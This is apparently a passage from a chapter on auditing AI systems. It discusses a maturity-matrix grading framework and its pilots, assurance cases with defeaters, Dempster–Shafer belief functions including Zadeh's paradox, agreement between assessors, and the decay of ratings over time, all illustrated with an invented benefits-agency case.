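The assessor first finds the people who fill six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of affected communities. One person may have several roles. A *responsibility assignment matrix* lists the roles down the side and, across the top, the stages of the system's life, from deciding what problem to solve to monitoring. Each cell records how involved that role was at that stage. The assessor fills in a new matrix for each system and uses it to decide which stages to ask each person about.

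Next, under the protocol, the assessor interviews people about their responsibilities at each stage and the tools or processes they used to meet them. The assessor also collects data, source code, models and documents.

The assessor then scores the system on a *maturity matrix*, a table that describes poor and good practice. The matrix has 41 subcategories, each scored once for process and once for outcome, which makes 82 scores. The levels are 1 (lagging), 2 (basic), 3 (intermediate) and 4 (industry-leading). For example, the outcome score for monitoring is 1 if there is no monitoring system. A score of 4 requires working tools with alerts that staff use regularly, and regular interviews with users and affected people.

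The final grade depends on the lowest score:

| Final grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1. Inadequate access | The assessor could not score at least one subcategory |
| 2. Below baseline expectations | At least one score is 1 |
| 3. Meets the baseline, but not best practice | The lowest score is 2 |
| 4. Meets best practice | Every score is 3 or 4 |

The assessor grades each stage this way, and the overall grade equals the lowest stage grade. Scores of 4, 4, 4, 3 and 1 would therefore produce a grade of 2. Raising the 1 to a 3 would move the system straight to the top grade.

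With 82 scores, a weakest-link rule is very sensitive to mistakes. Suppose an assessor wrongly scores 2% of sound subcategories as 1, and the mistakes are independent. The chance that a faultless system gets at least one 1 is 1 − 0.98⁸², or about 81%. With five scores, it would be about 10%. An assessor who uses this framework should have a colleague check every 1 before settling the grade.

The separate grade for inadequate access usefully stops assessors from guessing, but its place at the bottom of the scale is awkward. A system with one missing document gets the same grade whether it has ten known failures or none. An organisation that expected a 2 might prefer to withhold something and receive a 1, because a 1 sounds more like a problem with the visit than with the system. The framework's report template reduces this risk by showing every subcategory score alongside the grade.

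### What the pilots tested

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had already withdrawn it. They interviewed four employees there. The other was a model for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, which was still testing it. They interviewed seven people there, including three end-users.

The interviews turned up problems at both organisations. A leader at the private firm said the business had been eager to show it was doing something with AI, and the team had gone ahead with little evidence that the tool was feasible. At the public agency, an end-user wanted solid information on how the model affected people but had no way to get it. Three successive teams had worked on that model, so some knowledge of its history was lost when people left.

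The researchers collected no data, performance records or documents in either pilot. The report template bases process scores on interviews and outcome scores on collected material, so the pilots tested only the interview half of the method. Under the framework's rules, an assessment without that material would receive grade 1. Nobody from an affected community took part, and an end-user doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions.

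The first pilot also helped shape the maturity matrix that the researchers then applied to it, so the pilot was partly a design exercise. Neither system was in ordinary use, so it remains unclear how the framework would perform on one that was.

The researchers recruited six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance through their own contacts and referrals. The experts gave their views on the framework after a short presentation, without using it. Most found it sound, and several thought professionals could learn it easily. Three warned of errors, including inconsistent judgements between assessors. One could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to third-party assurance. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance, sponsors the university centre that helped fund the work. It is fair to call this evidence exploratory, as the researchers do.

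### Assurance cases and defeaters

A rating shows where the assessor ended up, but a reader who disagrees also needs to see the reasoning. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power set it out in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links a claim to the evidence for it. Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, propose extending the method from safety to ethical goals such as fairness, and describe a six-step procedure for building a case. At the benefits agency, the steps might produce this for part three of the claim:

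1. *Identify the claim.* Caseworkers examine each recommended denial before confirming it.
2. *Define its terms.* "Examine" means reading the application and the proof of earnings.
3. *Choose a strategy.* Argue from the sign-offs in the log.
4. *State what the strategy assumes.* Caseworkers sign off only after reading.
5. *Work out the argument.* Every denial has a sign-off, and every sign-off follows a reading, so caseworkers read every file.
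6. *Identify the evidence.* The log extract and the 150 letters that the assessor traced back to it.

The fourth step matters most. The evidence in step six is good, but in an ordinary report "every denial has a sign-off" could easily become "caseworkers examine every denial" without anyone noticing the assumption in between. Lee and colleagues describe an argument as the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. Here the rule is that a sign-off shows a caseworker examined the denial, and it is false.

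A *defeater* is a recorded reason why the argument may fail. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished defeaters that *rebut* a conclusion, by giving reason to think it false, from those that *undercut* it, by breaking the link between the evidence and the conclusion. Defeaters can have defeaters of their own:

| Defeater | What it attacks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The median review takes 14 seconds | The assumption that reading comes before sign-off | Stands |
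| Caseworkers may read files on paper first | The 14-second defeater | Rejected for the queue as a whole, open for two caseworkers |
| Caseworkers caught only nine of 60 planted errors | The claim itself | Stands |
| Planted errors may be harder to spot than real ones | The planted-error defeater | Rejected, because caseworkers caught an even smaller share of the model's real errors |

An assessor should record defeaters that nobody has investigated yet. Naik and colleagues do this for their own ratings. Their software confirmed that 99% of the passages the judges quoted were in the cited files, but a genuine quotation may not support the rating attached to it. They list this as a defeater and acknowledge that they have not yet run the check that would measure it.

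The main objection to assurance cases is that the people who write them usually start from the conclusion they want. After an RAF Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Defeaters help only if someone has a reason to look for them, so it is best to have someone who did not write the case do so.

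### Leaving belief uncommitted

The two caseworkers' claim that they read on paper has been neither confirmed nor ruled out, and an ordinary probability expresses this badly. A probability of 50% can mean that strong evidence on each side balances out, or that there is hardly any evidence. *Belief functions*, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, distinguish these cases. The assessor divides a total of 1 between belief for a claim, belief against it, and an uncommitted remainder.

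Part two of the agency's claim is that the workflow enforces a sign-off. An assessor might assign this a belief of 0.6 based on the failed attempt to bypass the queue, leaving 0.4 uncommitted, and a belief of 0.7 based on the 150 traced letters, leaving 0.3 uncommitted. *Dempster's rule* combines independent pieces of evidence by multiplying their shares, so the uncommitted share becomes 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Because neither piece of evidence suggests that the claim is false, belief against it stays at zero and belief in it rises to 1 − 0.12 = 0.88.

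The accounting scholar Rajendra Srivastava and Shafer applied this to auditing in *Belief-Function Formulas for Audit Risk* (1992). They treated audit risk as the *plausibility* of a material error, which is 1 minus the belief that there is none. In the agency example, the plausibility that the workflow fails to enforce a sign-off is 0.12. This means that the evidence has not yet ruled failure out, not that the assessor has found a 12% chance of failure. Plausibility is arguably closer than probability to how auditors think about a clean but incomplete set of tests.

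When pieces of evidence conflict, Dempster's rule discards the contradictory combinations and scales up the rest to sum to 1. Suppose a caseworker's account supports part three with a weight of 0.6 and leaves 0.4 uncommitted, while the review times count against it with a weight of 0.7 and leave 0.3 uncommitted. The contradictory share is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The remaining 0.58 consists of 0.18 for, 0.28 against and 0.12 uncommitted. Dividing each by 0.58 gives 0.31 for, 0.48 against and 0.21 uncommitted.

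### Zadeh's example

This scaling can produce strange results. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh imagined two doctors examining the same patient, for whom only one diagnosis can be right. The first doctor gives 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, while the second gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour.

The doctors agree only on a tumour, and that combination has a share of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as contradictory. It then divides 0.0001 by the remaining total, also 0.0001, which gives the tumour a belief of 1 even though each doctor thought it very unlikely.

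One reply is that the rule gave the correct result for its inputs. The first doctor gave concussion exactly zero, which rules it out, and the second did the same to meningitis. If both doctors are perfectly reliable, a tumour is the only possibility left. On this view, the mistake was to treat them as perfectly reliable when they disagreed so badly. Shafer's remedy is to *discount* each source before applying the rule, by moving some of its belief to the uncommitted share.

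| Diagnosis | No discount | Each doctor discounted by 1% | Each doctor discounted by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 0 | 0.490 | 0.469 |
| Concussion | 0 | 0.490 | 0.469 |
| Brain tumour | 1 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Uncommitted | 0 | 0.005 | 0.053 |

Even a 1% discount removes the absurd result. It does not settle which doctor is right, nor should it. The discounted figures also express less uncertainty than they appear to, because the uncommitted share is tiny even though the doctors flatly contradict each other. Some later rules move the contradictory share to "uncommitted" instead of discarding it, which would leave almost everything undecided here. Whatever the rule, a contradictory share of 0.9999 is a reason to examine the patient again before combining the diagnoses.

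Discounting requires a figure for each source's reliability, and nobody has measured how reliable the agency's caseworkers or logs are. Dempster's rule also requires independent sources, as multiplying likelihood ratios does. Srivastava and Sah accept belief functions as one of several ways to express confidence, but they require any such method to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the conclusions held with 90% confidence are right. Few assessors learn the truth often enough to check this. Belief functions are therefore probably more useful to an assessor for reporting than for calculating. For example, "mostly against, with a fifth undecided" describes the evidence better than "31% likely".

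### Whether a second assessor would agree

If a second assessor examined the same agency and gave it a different grade, the board would learn more about the assessors than about the denial review. Few assessment schemes measure how often assessors disagree in this way.

In *MedSkillAudit*, two experts were within one rank of each other for 74.7% of the skills. The automated audit came within one rank of the experts' consensus for 82.7% but matched it exactly for only 29.3%. Agreement within one rank can sound better than it is, because two people choosing ratings at random on a four-level scale would reach it 62.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues warn that assessors may interpret the same material differently when a scheme relies on checklists and written justifications.

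When a rule turns scores into a grade, a small difference in one score can change the grade. If a second assessor gave the agency's error-catching a 2 instead of a 1, the mean would rise from 3.2 to 3.4, but under the Carnegie Mellon rules the grade would go from "below baseline expectations" to "meets the baseline". If two assessors agreed on each of five scores 60% of the time, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all five only about 8% of the time.

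The evidence that assessors see may matter more than how they judge it. When Naik and colleagues had new panels of language-model judges rate the same files, 27 of 30 agents got the same level. In another comparison, the panel changed and, for most agents, so did the selection of files. Only 11 of 22 agents got the same level, which was no better than chance, even though the panels agreed 84% of the time when both rated a capability.

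This happened because a panel that hadn't seen a crucial file often left a capability unrated, and one unrated capability could change the level. Measuring agreement only on capabilities that both panels rated would have missed the problem. All the judges also came from one family of models, so their agreement on fixed files may partly reflect shared tendencies.

Human assessors choose their own interviews and samples, so two of them will seldom collect the same evidence. A fair test of a rating therefore has a second person repeat both the collection and the scoring, at least for a few items. That takes time, and most budgets will allow only a cheaper test, in which two people score the same evidence separately before comparing notes. Assessors who use the cheaper test should state alongside its result that only the scoring was repeated.

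Huang and colleagues use software that always turns the same scores into the same result, and they proved that a stronger control can never make the result worse. Fixed rules like these remove disagreement about how to combine the scores, but people still have to agree on the scores themselves.

### How long a rating holds

It will always be true that 12 of the 150 sampled denials were wrong, but that finding eventually stops being good evidence about the denials the agency is issuing today.

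Srivastava and Sah argue that confidence in a decision decays as the system and its surroundings change, and that organisations should set the date of the next assessment by the speed of that decay instead of by the calendar. They illustrate this with a formula in which confidence starts at Conf₀ and shrinks at a rate λ:

Conf(t) = Conf₀ × e^(−λt)

Suppose confidence starts at 0.9 and the decision requires at least 0.7. With a decay rate λ of 0.02 a month, the assessment lasts about 12 and a half months. At 0.1 a month, it lasts two and a half. Srivastava and Sah stress that the formula is only an illustration and that real decay often comes in jumps. Nobody has measured λ for a benefits agency, so the formula is useful for its general point that a fast-changing system needs more frequent checks.

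Jumps are easier to handle, because an assessor can list them in advance. Under the *AgentStripes* rules, a result applies to one version and lapses with the next release. Evidence from running the agent also lapses if the model behind it changes, and an assessor must repeat any result older than 12 months before anyone reuses it. These defaults are sensible, but applied strictly, they would cancel a rating after a trivial correction to a help page. For a use case, the triggers should also include changes around the model, such as a new case screen, a higher weekly target or a different income limit.

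In the invented case, the agency's vendor installs a new model two months after the assessor reports. The same update redesigns the case screen so that the proof of earnings appears beside the recommendation. The findings do not all lapse together:

- The written rule still exists, so that finding stands, although the policy may now describe an old screen.
- The block on unsigned letters needs another test in a copy of the system, which takes a few minutes.
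- The 15% catch rate for planted errors no longer describes the current review, because the new screen may make errors easier to see.
- The 8% error rate among denials no longer applies either, since both the model and the review have changed.

If nothing but the model had changed, the catch rate for obvious errors would have remained a reasonable guide, but only for a while, because caseworkers who saw fewer mistakes might have started to read even less carefully.

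The grade of 1 for catching errors shouldn't rise after the update until someone has planted new errors and sampled new denials, even if the agency calls the update an improvement, which it could be. The board also needs to know that an update has happened, and it might not if the vendor can replace the model without notice. The agency could require notice in its contract and have the case system record the model's version beside every recommendation, so that later readers can find the first denial that the assessment doesn't cover.
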